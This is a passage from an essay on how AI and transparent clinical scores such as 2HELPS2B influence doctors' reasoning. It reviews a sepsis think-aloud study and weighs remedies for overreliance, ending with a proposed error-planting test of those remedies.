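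In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how AI information affects doctors' reasoning. After observing six intensive care teams, they asked 25 doctors to think aloud while choosing treatment for four complicated sepsis patients. Each doctor had AI help for three of them. For one patient, every AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display for that patient, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those gave them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. Mentioning a treatment can therefore lead a doctor to consider it, whether or not there is a good argument for it.

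Another display showed unusual facts about the patient. It flagged a woman's history of heart valve disease, which might have made extra fluid dangerous, although her latest heart scan showed no such disease. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for further evidence and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. Facts typical of the patient's condition had no noticeable influence. The study did not measure whether these decisions were correct, but it suggests that doctors pay more attention to what is unusual about a patient than to a full explanation of the model.

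### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to ask clinicians for their own estimate before showing them the model's. In the apartment experiments, the disadvantage of a visible formula disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated first, though that experiment also differed from the others in other respects. Fok and Weld warn that methods that force people to think harder can improve accuracy but be slower, more effortful and less satisfying to use. A hospital might therefore use this extra step only when an error would be serious and the model's estimate is close to the threshold.

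Familiarity with a short score may also weaken this remedy. In a pilot for the third experiment, people estimated each price just before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-fact formula gave first estimates that were already closer to the prediction, probably because they had begun to use the formula themselves. A doctor who knows 2HELPS2B by heart may do the same, and the first estimate would then repeat the score instead of being independent of it. The doctor would have learned something useful about seizure risk, but would be less likely to notice a patient whom the score does not fit.

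A warning about unusual patients addresses that problem more directly, and it has the best evidence of these remedies because the fourth apartment experiment randomly assigned whether participants received such warnings. But the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual and warned people only about those. A hospital would need a rule or a second model to identify unusual patients, and clinicians would probably start to ignore the warning if it appeared too often. For 2HELPS2B, the warning could cover patients who were rare in the original data, such as those with inflammatory diseases, but not missed doses that only the patient's wife knows about.

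Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's details until someone asks for them, but they did not test this. The insulin system hides its explanation until the user clicks. This reduces clutter, but the clinicians who most need to check the advice may be the least likely to click. Hiding the details also makes little sense for a six-item score, because the details are the inputs that the doctor should confirm.

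A system could instead present evidence for and against several options and recommend none of them. Fok and Weld think this may keep people involved in the decision and reduce the influence of a single answer. But this evidence takes longer to read, and the doctors' response to the mention of diuretics shows that even the choice of options can sway them.

A hospital could test which of these remedies works for its own score by planting errors. For 2HELPS2B, it could randomly show doctors either the total alone or the total with all six items, and include some patients with a wrong entry and others with an important fact that the score leaves out. If doctors caught half the errors with the total alone and 65% with the items visible, the hospital would need about 170 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. None of these experiments tested a transparent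 clinical score in this way.
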